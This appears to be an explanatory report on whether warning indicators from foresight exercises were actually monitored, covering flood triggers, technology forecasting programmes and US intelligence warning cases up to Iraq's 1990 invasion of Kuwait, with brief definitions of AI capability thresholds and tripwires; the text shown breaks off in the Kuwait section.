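# Were warning indicators from past foresight exercises ever monitored, and what does the record mean for AI tripwires?

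## What is a warning indicator, and what counts as monitoring it?

A warning indicator is an observable sign that a particular future has become more or less likely. Governments, companies and research groups often publish lists of indicators at the end of a foresight exercise, which is an organised study of possible futures, such as a scenario project, an expert survey or a simulated crisis. Intelligence agencies also keep such lists. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Cynthia Grabo (2002) dates the American ones to about 1948, when analysts began writing down the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. Pandemic planners, technology forecasters and, in recent years, AI companies have also drawn up lists. These lists are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone went back to them, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as monitoring.

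The Russian River often floods in Sonoma County, in northern California, and officials there watch its height at the Guerneville Bridge. That height is an indicator. Flood stage at the bridge is 32 feet. The National Weather Service, in *Definitions and General Terminology* (2019), defines flood stage as the height at which rising water begins to affect lives, property or commerce. The 32-foot mark is a threshold, the value or state at which an indicator counts as reached.

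A threshold becomes a trigger when someone attaches an action to it in advance. Sonoma County's *Russian River Flood Plan* (2023) contains several triggers. If the Weather Service predicts that the river will pass flood stage within 48 hours, the county puts a second watch officer on duty and alerts the staff of its emergency operations centre. If the predicted crest is up to 35 feet within 24 hours, the county partially opens the centre and starts evacuations. If the predicted crest is 36 feet or more, the county opens the centre fully, and officials can start that process 36 hours ahead.

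All of these triggers depend on forecasts, because by the time the water stands at 32 feet the harm has begun. The time between a warning and the event is the lead time, and the county's planners assumed they would have at least 24 hours. A plan that assumes this would be useless in some other places. On the Guadalupe River in Texas in July 2025, the water rose more than 25 feet in 45 minutes at some points, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Flooding Emergency Action Plan* (2026), a guide for campgrounds. Acting on forecasts also leads to false alarms, in which an indicator appears but the event does not follow. Lowering the threshold gives a county more lead time but also more false alarms. Hydrology alone can't settle where to set it, because the choice also involves weighing the harm to people who evacuate for nothing against the harm to people who stay too long.

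Grabo, who worked on warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, also insisted on distinguishing indicators from indications. An indicator is a step that analysts expect an adversary to take, or think it may take. An indication is information that the step is under way. Publishing a list of indicators therefore doesn't require observing anything. At Guerneville, the 32-foot mark in the plan is an indicator, and a reading of 32 feet on a January night is an indication.

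Some listed indicators can't be observed in practice. In *Monitoring Emerging Issues* (2021), Hines, Baldwin and colleagues, who designed a small monitoring system for the US Forest Service, repeat older advice that an indicator has little or no use if nobody can feasibly collect data on it. If a scenario report lists "falling trust in institutions", somebody still has to decide which survey to read, how often, and how large a fall would matter.

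### Four kinds of list

A sign of a threat is something that an opponent does, or that happens in nature, before the danger arrives. Grabo's lists are the model. They include call-ups of reservists, movements of supplies and military alerts, with a dozen or more separate entries for mobilisation alone. The opponent decides whether these signs appear and has strong reasons to hide them. Grabo warned that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and that the best collection system will detect an even smaller fraction. The height of a river is also a sign of this kind, but it is easier to monitor than an army's preparations.

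A signpost is an indicator chosen to show which of several scenarios, or which stage of a technology, is arriving. One example in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) is the petrol price, and the price and performance of batteries and alternative fuels, at which a shift away from the petrol engine becomes likely. The petrol price is public, but monitoring a signpost takes patience because it may take a decade to move. The Council also complained that forecasters usually do their work in one short burst and so miss the signals that emerge afterwards.

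Preparedness tasks are things the planners themselves must do, so a checklist of completed tasks shows how prepared they are but doesn't track the danger. The floodplain managers tell campgrounds to keep a checklist of equipment, test the batteries in torches and weather radios, and have eight or nine radios for seven cabins. Similar tasks in a pandemic plan would be filling a stockpile or training laboratory staff.

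Capability thresholds for AI models are the newest of the four. Each one describes something a model might be able to do, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers look for it with a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do a particular dangerous or important task. In AI policy, a tripwire is a capability whose appearance is meant to trigger new safeguards or a halt. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated threshold. Such commitments entered company policy in 2023. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking model capabilities to required safeguards. The arrangement resembles the one at Guerneville in having a measurement, a level and an action. But at Guerneville the Weather Service forecasts the crest and the county evacuates, whereas an AI company will often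 test its own model, judge the result and pay for the response.

Good work on one of these lists is weak evidence of good work on the others, because different things make their items change. A camp can have fresh batteries in every torch but nobody watching the river, or a well-kept river gauge nearby but no plan for when the water rises. According to the Association of State Floodplain Managers, hearings made it clear that Camp Mystic, where 28 people died in the Texas flood, had no comprehensive emergency plan.

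It is easy to make the same mistake with larger institutions. Suppose a health ministry announces that it has carried out most of the recommendations from a pandemic exercise. That is evidence about preparedness tasks, not about whether any office was watching for the next virus. A research group that charts AI test scores every month is following signposts, but no company has to act on its charts. A company might carefully test each of its own models against its thresholds and still have a poor idea of how fast the rest of the field is progressing.

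### Five stages of follow-up

"Monitoring" can mean anything from describing an indicator in an appendix to having someone watch it around the clock. To keep the cases comparable, we ask the same five questions about each: whether anyone listed the indicator, assigned it, measured it, reported it and acted on it. We devised this test for this report, and it is not an established standard.

| Stage | What has to have happened | Evidence that would show it | The river at Guerneville |
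| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed | Someone wrote the indicator down | A dated document | The county's flood plan, with river heights |
| Assigned | A person or office took on the job of watching it | A duty roster, a job description, a budget | The county's watch officers |
| Measured | Someone took readings, and went on taking them | A series of dated readings | Gauge readings and crest forecasts |
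| Reported | A reading reached someone with the power to decide | An alert or briefing with a known recipient | Alerts to the emergency centre, whose director declares each phase |
| Acted on | That person did something because of the reading | A decision that follows the report and refers to it | Evacuations, road closures, shutting off low-lying sewers |

The right-hand column needs some caution because it comes from a plan. A plan is good evidence that someone listed an indicator and assigned somebody to watch it, but evidence for the other three stages has to come from the record of a real flood. Sonoma County reports opening its emergency centre for floods ten times since 1995, which is decent evidence that officials act when the river rises. The count does not show which reading reached whom before each decision.

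A plan can appear to assign monitoring without making anyone responsible for it. The floodplain managers give "staff will monitor the weather radio" as an example of a weak instruction. Their stronger version has a named duty officer who must stay awake, listen continuously and check the river every 15 minutes. Work on climate adaptation addresses the same problem. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* is largely about who should monitor what, when and for whom. Even an accurate and prompt measure may have no office assigned to receive it, and *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* includes "institutional connectivity" among its criteria for a good signpost, alongside measurability, timeliness and reliability.

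Reporting is a separate stage because readings don't always reach the people who could act on them. Grabo thought a warning was useless if it existed only in the analyst's mind. In river forecasting, the reporting threshold is called the "alert stage", which the National Weather Service's glossary defines as the water level at which officials such as the county sheriff are told of a possible flood.

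Action is the hardest stage to score. If an indicator never reaches its threshold, there is nothing to act on, and the stage stays open. If a decision-maker studies a reading and decides against acting, the stage is unmet, but that is very different from nobody seeing the reading, and it may not be a failure. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, counts a warning as politically successful even when leaders dismiss it, provided they dismiss it on its substance. A warning can also succeed without preventing the event. Ikani treats the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success because the Biden administration received and accepted them.

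Ikani's scheme grades warnings on analysis, communication and reception, each on a scale from complete failure to full success. These correspond roughly to the measuring, reporting and acting stages. The two earlier stages are included because a foresight list can be abandoned before anyone has produced an analysis to grade. Ikani's argument for grading by degree still applies, because a programme can measure well and report badly, and a single verdict of "monitored" or "not monitored" would not show where it failed.

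### What the public record leaves out

Much of the relevant monitoring was or is secret, and secrecy mostly makes agencies look less watchful than they were. Grabo's handbook was classified in 1972, and a condensed version became public only in 2002. In October 1962, American intelligence agencies could not mention the Soviet missiles in Cuba in their usual publications during the week between the missiles' discovery and President Kennedy's speech about them. Someone who later read only those publications would conclude that nobody had noticed the missiles. Confidential test results can likewise make an AI company look less watchful than it is.

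The public record can also make measurement and reporting look better than they were, because agencies have some say in what becomes public. Grabo complained that managers of collection systems used post-mortems to present facts as if analysts had had them all at the time, perhaps most often with budgets in mind.

Lapsed projects are hard to identify for a different reason, which is that few people announce that they have stopped monitoring. River gauges are unusual because the US Geological Survey keeps a public map, the *Endangered, Discontinued and Rescued Streamgages Mapper*, of gauges at risk of closure and those it has closed or saved in the past thirteen months. The map still misses some threatened gauges. In August 2024, Montana officials learned of two that never appeared on it because funding was found so quickly, according to Montana DNRC's *MT Stream Gage Program Annual Report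 2025* (2025).

A scenario project has no such map. Its participants go back to their ordinary jobs, as Hines and colleagues observe, and the website stays up. Readers who trust its old promise of annual updates will overestimate the monitoring. But the lack of published updates doesn't prove that monitoring ended, because a former member could still be filling in a spreadsheet privately.

Official inquiries are the richest source because they have access to witnesses and internal papers, but governments generally order them after something has gone wrong. If sixty of a hundred warning programmes work and forty fail, and half the failures but none of the successes lead to an inquiry, all twenty inquiries will be into failures. Someone who looked only at those inquiries would see a failure rate of 100 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent. Ikani notes that research on warning has also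 concentrated on single cases of failure, while successes are less visible and often stay classified. A warning that works can even look like a false alarm, because someone averted the threat in time.

Inquiries also start with a disaster and work backwards to the signs that preceded it. Investigators therefore have little reason to count the years in which the same signs appeared and no disaster followed, so their reports can make an indicator look more reliable than it was.

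These biases affect some institutions more than others, so they don't cancel out. The lack of a public record is weak evidence that an intelligence agency did no monitoring, but ten years without a published reading is much stronger evidence when a project's whole purpose was to inform the public.

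## Did technology foresight programmes keep tracking their signposts?

Most technology foresight is done in the open, and practitioners admit that follow-up is rare. Hines and colleagues write that futurists have urged their clients to monitor for decades, but that the advice has typically "fallen on deaf ears". Clients were reluctant to spend the time or money. Hines, the lead author, wrote more bluntly on his blog that clients weren't all that interested, which he translated as "they wouldn't pay for it".

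This testimony comes from people who sell foresight and who had just designed a cheap monitoring method they hoped clients would adopt. They give no figures for how many clients refused. Still, consultants have little reason to advertise that clients ignore their advice. The team's literature search also suggests that monitoring was uncommon, since otherwise somebody would presumably have written a usable manual. Global Business Network, a leading scenario consultancy for two decades, had published general advice on choosing indicators. The oil company Shell had devoted a 2011 publication to signals and signposts for its energy scenarios, but the team found no concrete procedure in it. Other methods were too detailed for a small group of volunteers to carry out.

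### A pilot for the US Forest Service

Hines and colleagues piloted their method with the Northern Research Station of the US Forest Service. The station already had a horizon scanning system, an organised search for early signs of change across a field, in this case forestry. Since 2016, volunteers and foresight students had been saving articles, blog posts and videos to a shared online library, which held more than 2,000 items after four years. Such scanning finds new issues, and the pilot added a way to check whether those issues were getting closer.

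The team chose six issues from the library and placed each on one of three horizons: more than 15 years away, 5 to 15 years away, or within 5 years. An issue on the nearest horizon should already be on the Forest Service's agenda.

Before looking for anything new, the team tested the idea on past data about high-tech wood products. Searching the library by tag found 38 items, and a broader search found another 83. The first search would have missed far fewer if the volunteers had tagged consistently. The number of items published each year rose from 4 in 2014 to 14 in 2016 and 29 in 2018, then levelled off at 27 in 2019. Early items came mostly from specialist blogs and trade bodies, but by 2019 Forbes, Bloomberg and the Washington Post were covering wooden skyscrapers. The team concluded that the issue had moved from the far horizon to the middle one.

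This test led to a five-step method. The monitors define the issue, choose indicators, search for them, keep relevant items that match none of the indicators, and tag everything consistently. In practice the indicators were search terms. Wood products had three ("wood skyscrapers", "cross-laminated" and "wood alternatives"), and climate migration had eight, including "climate refugees" and "extreme weather events". Each team member took two issues, and the team met weekly.

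The searches produced 110 items, although the published counts for the six issues add up to 107. The team assigned 59 items to the near horizon, 39 to the middle and 12 to the far.

| Issue | Items found | Movement since 2016, in the team's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-tech wood products | 32 | From the far horizon well into the middle one |
| Forests and human health | 20 | Probably the most of the six, with "forest bathing" close to the near horizon |
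| Climate migrants | 16 | From the edge of the middle horizon almost to the near one |
| Buildings covered in trees | 15 | The least of the six, still on the far horizon |
| Genetics in forests | 14 | From the far horizon to about the centre of the middle one |
| Climate-related tipping points in social attitudes | 10 | From the far horizon firmly into the middle one |

The number of items is a poor guide to how much an issue moved. Buildings covered in trees produced more items than social tipping points but moved less, and the team suspected that good public relations had raised the count. The count for genetics is low because the monitor was told to keep only items that mentioned forestry. Finds of every kind fell in spring 2020, when the pandemic crowded other subjects out of the news. The pilot therefore mostly measured press attention, and the last column of the table gives the team's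 approximate view of what that attention meant. The team also set no level at which an issue would go to a decision-maker, so someone at the Forest Service could have read all 110 items without learning whether to act.

The pilot lasted an academic year, and the team spent more of it designing the process than testing it. The authors declared no financial support for the research. Two of them worked for the Forest Service, so the results reached people inside the agency, but the article describes no briefing to a senior official and no decision that followed. It presents the method as a starting point for others. The team left some questions open, including whether the scanning volunteers should take on monitoring permanently or a separate group should do it, which suggests that no one had been permanently assigned the job in 2021.

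### A design for permanent monitoring

A decade earlier, the US Defense Intelligence Agency's Defense Warning Office and the Pentagon's director of defence research and engineering had asked the National Research Council for something far more ambitious. They wanted to avoid surprise by "disruptive" technologies, meaning ones with sudden and unexpected effects. The council set up a committee and published two reports in 2010. The committee's main idea was the persistent forecast, which its operators keep revising as new data and methods arrive.

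The committee laid out eight steps for building such a system. First, the operators interview the people who will use it and agree on its mission. Second, they secure staff and money. Third, they choose forecasting methods, including backcasting, in which forecasters imagine a disruption and work backwards to the events that would have to come before it. Those events become the signposts. Fourth, the operators gather information continuously and label each item with its date, origin and quality.

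In the fifth step, the operators rank the technologies by likely impact and lead time, and use the ranking to decide which signals to track and where to set the thresholds. In the sixth, they build the monitoring and alert tools, and in the seventh, they give decision-makers a way to shift resources as the odds change. In the last step, they audit their own record, including the disruptions they missed.

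The National Research Council committee wanted alert thresholds set low for high-impact signals and high for low-impact ones. A faint hint of a new kind of weapon might raise an alert, while a promising consumer gadget would need much stronger evidence. This accepts more false alarms where a missed warning would do the most harm. The committee also wanted escalation rules that would send alerts about high-impact developments to other analysts or to decision-makers. It left the system's eventual operators to decide who would receive these alerts and how quickly they had to respond.

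The definition of a signpost in the glossary to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) is stricter than most. A signpost has to be recognisable, so that reasonable people would agree on whether it has happened, and actionable, meaning important enough to require a decision and a response. A signal is any relevant piece of data, and the report's example is Apple placing a large order for touch screens with a Chinese supplier. Being actionable makes a signpost similar to a trigger, except that nobody has to choose the response in advance.

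The committee put "substantial and sufficient long-term financial support" first on its list under staff and money. It expected the system to take several years to get right and thought reliable funding was critical throughout.

### The platforms the committee reviewed

The committee also examined three existing systems. The National Research Council had looked for systems that tried to track several fields of technology and whose senior staff would meet the committee, so the three were not a random sample. They were probably better than average, but each lacked something that tracking would need.

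TechCast, which William Halal launched at George Washington University in 1998, came closest to being persistent. About a hundred volunteer experts estimated when a technology would come into use, how large its market would be, and how confident they were. Each new estimate automatically updated the forecast, and by the time of the review the site covered 70 areas of technology. But TechCast didn't publish the signposts needed to keep tracking a forecast, so users could see that the experts had moved a date forward but not which event, if any, had changed their minds.

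Delta Scan was the UK government Horizon Scanning Centre's database on science and technology. Its sister database, Sigma Scan, covered public policy and social issues. The Centre and the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, drew on more than 250 experts to produce 100 short papers looking up to 50 years ahead. One paper forecast that by 2015 government, industry, retailers and consumers would probably all be widely using radio tags to identify and track objects. Because the forecast included a date, somebody could easily have checked it in 2015.

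According to the committee, the Centre used the results to test its assumptions and to pick "contingency trigger points to monitor", and the forecast helped to steer programmes and budgets. This is the best evidence of use for any of the three, but it is about the forecast, and the committee names no trigger point that anyone later reached or acted on. The committee also thought Delta Scan needed more signposts and more frequent forecasts. New signals had no immediate effect because staff had to finish every step of one cycle before issuing another forecast.

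The Centre also supported scanning in a wide range of UK departments, including the one responsible for foreign aid, according to *A Review of Strategic Foresight in International Development* (Bingley, 2014). Bingley thanks an official whose title was Head of Foresight Follow-up at the Government Office for Science, so the British government at one point assigned follow-up to a named person. The title doesn't establish that the job included watching signposts, since it could have consisted of persuading departments to read old reports.

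In 2007 the American sponsors themselves commissioned a system called X2, later renamed Signtific, which the Institute for the Future built. Experts attended seven workshops around the world and posted signals to an online platform, where other experts could rate each one for likelihood and impact. By November 2008 the Institute had invited 235 experts, and their subject groups had posted 697 signals and 262 forecasts. More than half of the signals came from experts in the United States. Too few people took part in each forecast to give meaningful estimates.

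Some of the forecasts would also have been impossible to monitor. One reads "Soft technology will be a protagonist for innovations in the twenty-first century," and reasonable people could disagree about whether that had happened.

In its first report, the committee was fairly generous about Signtific and thought any of the three platforms could serve as the foundation for something better. Its second report was meant to evaluate what Signtific had produced, but the National Research Council explains that the committee found the output "of no use" for forecasting disruptive technologies, and its task changed. Nobody had recorded the region and culture each entry came from, and the data were too thin to show whether younger contributors forecast differently from established experts. There were also too few signals and signposts to track anything successfully, which suggests that few of the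 hundreds of entries were usable.

The only part of Signtific known to have survived is its game platform, a tool for generating ideas about the future rather than checking old ones. The Institute for the Future's *Signtific Lab* (2009) describes the platform as the first version of the Foresight Engine, which the Institute went on using to collect ideas from the public. Three public games about space in early 2009 attracted 615 registered players. The Institute published a report summing up the project in July 2009. Two web searches found no record of when, or whether, it closed the Signtific site.

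### Version 1.0 and what came after it

The committee had no usable data to evaluate, so it devoted its second report to designing a replacement. At a workshop it held in November 2009, specialists in forecasting, software and social networks sketched possible systems. The committee concluded that existing methods and technology were good enough to build a "version 1.0". One of the six functions it required was tracking, which meant collecting new signals and comparing them with a roadmap of the events leading to each imagined future.

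The National Research Council estimated that this version would cost $5 million to $10 million to build and maintain. It recommended that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies provide the first $1 million to $2 million, and that the development team raise the rest from companies, charities and governments at home and abroad. The first report had insisted on secure long-term support, but a team that has to look for investors can't guarantee that it will still be monitoring in ten years.

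Two web searches for a follow-up found no public record that anyone built the system. A classified version might exist, since the committee wanted an internal platform for sensitive work alongside the open one. But the open platform depended on attracting contributors from many countries in their own languages, so it is hard to see how anyone could have run it without leaving a public trace.

The nearest thing to a successor to the committee's proposals was a pair of linked programmes in the Pentagon's research and engineering office. AFCEA's *Military Trolls for Disruptive Technologies*, an article from an association of military communications specialists, doesn't connect them with those proposals. Technology Watch started with a known technology and used scientific papers and patents to judge whether it was emerging. Horizon Scanning looked for technologies the military did not yet know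 about. The office was running a prototype with one algorithm for patents and another for publications, and its staff turned such evidence into written assessments.

Their main difficulty was not knowing which signs to look for. Brian Beachkofski, who directed the office, told AFCEA that it needed to understand the "science of emergence", meaning the conditions that precede a technology's takeoff. The office had asked outsiders for information and found this science less mature than it expected. The Pentagon had no timetable for a system that could do both jobs.

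IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, was working on the same problem. Its FUSE programme sought ways to detect emerging technologies automatically and continuously in papers and patents. Its ForeST programme pooled the judgements of many experts to forecast scientific and technical milestones. Both programmes set out to develop methods, so even if they succeeded, someone else would have to do the monitoring. IARPA therefore commissioned interviews to find out whether other agencies would use such tools. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) reports the results, covering eleven agencies, from the CIA to the National Institutes of Health.

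Officials at these agencies thought they needed help keeping up with the present more than they needed forecasts. There was too much to read, and some technologies developed faster than analysts could follow. Agencies responsible for watching emerging technologies often concentrated on ones already available. One capability officials wanted but lacked was an alert when an indicator passed a preset threshold. The committee had described much the same tool six years earlier.

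Sylak-Glassman and colleagues also found widespread distrust of automated tools. The officials expected an analyst to interpret any output before it reached a decision-maker. That is sensible, but a timely alert can still be delayed if the analyst already has too much to read.

### How far each programme got

The table grades these programmes by the five stages. "Not established" means the evidence doesn't settle the question. The table omits FUSE and ForeST because they were research into methods.

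| Programme | Listed | Assigned | Measured | Reported | Acted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest Service pilot | Yes, as search terms | To a small team, for an academic year | Yes, during the pilot | To Forest Service researchers on the team | No action in the published account |
| TechCast | No published signposts | To its administrators | Expert opinion only, continuously | Through an online dashboard | Not established |
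| Delta Scan | In part | To the Horizon Scanning Centre | Not established | Forecasts reached planners | Forecasts affected budgets; no known response to a signpost |
| X2/Signtific | Many signals, few usable signposts | To the Institute for the Future, under contract | Too few ratings to use | To the committee | No; the committee rejected the data |
| The committee's version 1.0 | In outline | No public record | No public record | No public record | No public record |
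| Pentagon pilot | Patent and publication measures | To a Pentagon office | In a prototype | Planned, through staff assessments | Not established |

The table lists no decision that anyone made because a signpost had appeared. For the Forest Service and the Pentagon, this is partly because their pilots were short, and a slow-moving technology will rarely cross a threshold within a year or two. Delta Scan and TechCast ran for longer, but their signposts were weak or missing. The semiconductor industry's roadmap and Japan's repeated expert surveys are discussed later, with the other longer-lived programmes.

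### Why monitoring lapses

Practitioners, who would be paid for the monitoring, usually blame a lack of money. Clients buy foresight as a project that ends with a final report, and the cost of watching the signposts starts after the budget ends. The Forest Service pilot fits this explanation well, but Signtific had a defence contract and still produced almost nothing that anyone could track. TechCast doesn't fit either, since it had run for more than a decade on volunteer experts and the National Research Council thought it needed few resources to maintain. Money matters for a system with professional staff, but a cheap system can last if somebody wants to keep it going.

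The lack of an owner explains more of the record than the lack of money does. TechCast had one in its founder. The sponsors of the two 2010 reports had asked for advice, and the committee noted in the first report that it had not been asked to build anything. In the second, it treated the choice of a governing structure as outside its task and left it to a start-up group that did not yet exist, which made the recommendation easy to ignore. The 2016 interviews show a milder form of the same problem. While IARPA was paying for the research, analysts in eleven agencies could agree that threshold alerts would be useful without having to offer to run the service.

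Vague signposts make both problems worse. It is hard to define the job of watching for "soft technology", and even harder to justify a salary for it. The committee's two tests were whether people would agree that the event had happened and whether it would call for a decision. Much of what Signtific collected would have failed at least one of them. Numbers help with the first test. The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, keeps a State of the Future Index, which Bingley describes as a quantitative time series showing whether conditions seem likely to get better or worse. But a number that people agree on may still not call for a decision, as happened with the count of articles in the Forest Service pilot.

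The Pentagon pilot also raises the possibility that nobody knows which signs come first, a problem better management would not have solved. A river gauge works because hydrologists understand how water upstream becomes a flood downstream. No one has a comparable understanding of how a rise in patents leads to a technology that changes warfare. An office can therefore measure a great deal and still have no good reason to warn anyone, and a sponsor who sees this may be right to stop funding it.

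Some foresight practitioners would not see a neglected list of signposts as a failure. They think the benefit is the exercise itself, because participants learn to think differently about the future. Bingley found that writing on the effects of scenarios tends to concentrate on changes in individuals' "mental models", and suggested judging foresight by how far it improves decision-makers' futures literacy. *Applying Evaluation Thinking and Practice to Foresight*, a guide by Gardner, Barela and Bontoux (2024) for the Association of Professional Futurists, distinguishes foresight that supports planning from foresight that builds a shared vision or a group's capacity to think ahead. Tracking signposts may never have been the aim of the last two. The guide lists "milestones towards the future" among the things to evaluate in planning work, but none of its suggested questions is about whether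 anyone checked the milestones afterwards.

This view has some merit, but the evidence for it is thin. A minister who has spent two days working through a scenario may recognise its early signs years later without any list. The National Research Council's committee partly shared this view, since it wanted to judge forecasts by the insights and actions they produced rather than by how many came true. But Bingley found few outside evaluations of foresight anywhere in the world and called the evidence of its impact "compelling but largely anecdotal". Ministers also change jobs, and their successors, like anyone else who has only the published list, get none of the benefit of the discussion.

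## Did intelligence agencies track their attack indicators?

American intelligence agencies did much more to monitor their indicators than the technology programmes did. From the early 1950s until 1975, a committee in Washington met at least once a week to consider whether the Soviet Union or its allies were preparing for war, and for most of that time a permanent staff assembled the evidence. There is little doubt that the agencies listed warning signs and looked for them, but it is harder to establish whether analysts drew the right conclusions and whether leaders believed them.

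### How the Watch Committee worked

In the late 1940s, officers in several agencies kept a "check list" of Soviet moves and were supposed to form an informal network. By January 1950 the US Army had decided this wasn't enough and revived a proposal for a Watch Committee. *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, Patton's insider account from the end of the 1950s, describes the system that resulted. Senior officers from the main intelligence agencies sat on the committee, and the deputy director of central intelligence chaired it. Its staff of 25 worked at the National Indications Center, which had an intelligence officer on duty around the clock.

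The committee worked to a weekly cycle. Staff screened incoming information from Friday to Monday, and each agency held a preparatory meeting on Tuesday. The committee drafted its conclusions in a two- to three-hour meeting on Wednesday morning. That afternoon, members cleared the conclusions with their agency heads and sent them to officials around the world. A printed Watch Report summarising the evidence followed on Friday. In a crisis, the committee sometimes got a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after being called together.

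Patton and a few other specialists compiled the indicator lists. They defined indicators more strictly than Grabo did, counting only major actions that the Soviets had to take before they were ready to fight. They sorted these actions into four stages, from a long-term build-up to the last steps before an attack. Later actions were more urgent and more expensive, so a government was less likely to take them unless it meant to go to war.

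The specialists also planned separate lists for each branch of Soviet activity, including military medicine and the weather service, and for each source of information. Embassy staff in Moscow could watch for closed underground stations and missing fire engines, either of which might be a sign of civil defence preparations. Another list covered what a traveller might see from a train window.

Most of the information came from the agencies' ordinary collectors. When several signs seemed to fit a pattern, the specialists told collectors in the field which other steps to look for. The lists therefore helped direct the search as well as record its results.

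Patton admitted that the lists often went out of date quickly and that the specialists had produced nothing satisfactory on missiles, probably the most important subject. They had also dropped some useful filing methods because they took too much time. Patton wanted a national directory that would make someone responsible for every kind of warning information, "no matter how minor", which suggests that no one was clearly responsible for some signs.

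The system had no fixed threshold like the 32-foot mark at Guerneville. Some had proposed a machine that would weigh the indicators and give a "temperature" reading of the danger. Patton's colleagues hesitated, because the information would often be uncertain and the weights even more so. They preferred to look for patterns and issue warnings in degrees, from general unease to a firm statement that an attack was coming. None of these warnings committed the government to a particular response, so in this report's terms the committee had indicators but no triggers.

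The committee also largely confined itself to the Soviet Union, China and their allies, according to *Watchman for All Seasons*, an article released by the CIA.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

The committee existed to detect events like the Soviet preparations to invade Czechoslovakia. In January 1968 Alexander Dubcek became head of the Czechoslovak Communist Party and began liberal reforms that alarmed Moscow. CIA's retrospective *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, which draws on an essay by an agency historian, describes the military signs that followed. In May, American analysts learned that Soviet troops in Poland were moving towards the Czechoslovak border. On 23 July the Soviet Union began a supply exercise that worried them more, because it involved recalling reservists and taking vehicles from the civilian economy. By the end of the month, Polish and East German divisions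 were at high readiness and convoys in Hungary were heading for Czechoslovakia. In early August a CIA office reported that the Soviet command had completed enough preparations to invade if its political leaders wanted to.

Then Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders announced an understanding, most of the Politburo went on holiday, and Washington relaxed. Grabo points out in *Strategic Warning*, an article on the problem of timing, that the Soviet ability to invade was still growing. More divisions moved into Poland during the first half of August. The warning had lost force mainly because the time when people expected an invasion had passed.

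On 20 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, heard that Soviet leaders had interrupted their holidays for an urgent meeting. This and the continuing military alert convinced Helms and two senior analysts that an invasion was probably coming, and Helms told President Johnson. Johnson replied that the meeting was "to talk about us". He knew, but Helms did not, that the American and Soviet governments were about to announce arms talks. That night Soviet troops landed at Prague airport, starting an invasion by about 250,000 men.

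Verdicts on this episode differ. The CIA's retrospective calls the strategic warning ample, precise and accurate. NATO's Military Committee, quoted in Wiegrefe's *Western Spies Were Out in the Cold*, found that "not a single evaluation" had predicted the invasion. Both can be true, because American analysts reported that the Soviets could invade but did not judge whether they would. Grabo criticised them for putting off that judgement in the hope of clearer evidence at the last minute. They had one good excuse, because the Soviet leadership seems to have decided only on 18 August, and no list of military preparations could have revealed the decision before then.

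A better reception from Johnson probably would not have saved Czechoslovakia. The CIA's historians thought little short of a world war would have removed the troops once they were in.

### The October 1973 war

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, American analysts had good evidence but had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) describes secret reports from the preceding weeks. One from mid-September said that Syria was disguising preparations for war as training. Another, dated 29 September, set out a plan for at least four divisions to attack along an 80-kilometre front and said that brigade commanders already had their orders. The CIA sent these reports to a very small group of readers.

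The Watch Committee reported on 4 October that it did not expect war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. Even after news of the fighting reached Washington, the committee found no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive and suggested that one side might have been planning a raid.

Analysts misjudged the threat because they thought that Egypt and Syria would not start a war they expected to lose, and that Israel would know if an attack was coming. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had made threats before without carrying them out, and both armies had held similar exercises in earlier years. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state, had received private Soviet warnings that the Arabs were serious but had not passed them to the CIA.

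The warning system had also decayed. The National Indications Center had an explicit duty to watch but none to warn, and agencies had been sending relatively junior officers to the Watch Committee. In terms of the five stages, this was a failure of assignment as well as analysis, because it was much less clear who was responsible for telling the president what the signs meant than who was responsible for watching them.

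Israel made much the same error, though it had more at stake. Its prime minister, Golda Meir, had worried about an attack for months. According to the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, the defence minister and the head of military intelligence had reassured her that Syria would not fight without Egypt and that Egypt was not ready. On 5 October, military intelligence circulated a long list of signs that both armies had completed their preparations. Five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but Israel's leaders received a single official estimate and didn't know about the disagreement.

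Weeks of indicators had not changed the official estimate, but a telegram directly reporting that both armies would attack on 6 October did. It moved the estimate from "low probability" to near certainty, according to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*, and Israel began calling up its reserves. Israeli officers had counted on at least 48 hours' warning and got only a few hours.

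The surprise attack by Egypt and Syria led the agencies to replace the Watch Committee, which critics had complained about for years. CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) notes that the committee had "never really changed its way of doing business". In March 1975 a Strategic Warning Staff of ten analysts took its place, with the authority to issue warnings. When the agencies disagreed, the staff could publish its own interpretation instead of settling for one they could all accept. But its definition of strategic warning covered only the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China and North Korea, so it had no explicit duty to watch Egypt or Syria.

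### Kuwait, 1990

In 1990 Charles Allen was the United States' National Intelligence Officer for Warning, whose main job was to tell leaders about threats they might be overlooking. That July, Iraq accused Kuwait of overproducing oil and stealing it from a shared field, and moved divisions of its best troops, the Republican Guard, to the border. American satellites photographed the build-up, which reached about 100,000 troops. On 25 July Allen issued a "warning of war", putting the chance of an Iraqi military operation above 60 percent. On 1 August he issued a "warning of attack", and Iraq invaded early the next morning.

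This warning was specific, included a probability and came a week before the invasion. Most senior officials still thought until very late that Saddam Hussein was trying to frighten Kuwait into concessions, or would at most seize a strip of land. Arab leaders who knew him had told Washington that he wouldn't invade. The United States held a small exercise with the United Arab Emirates in late July, but it sent no force large enough to deter an invasion.

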